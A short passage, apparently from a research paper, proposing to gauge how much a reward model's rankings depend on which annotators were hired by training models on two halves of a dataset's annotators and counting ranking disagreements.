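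Berker and colleagues mention AI alignment as a possible application, since the result should not depend too much on which annotators a developer hired. Applying the method to one prompt requires several people's judgments of the same responses, which HH and PRISM do not provide. A developer could instead split a whole dataset's annotators into two halves, train a reward model on each half with each candidate loss, and count the pairs of new responses that the two models rank differently. This would measure how much each loss's results depend on the choice of annotators, though the count would also include disagreements caused by any instability in training.
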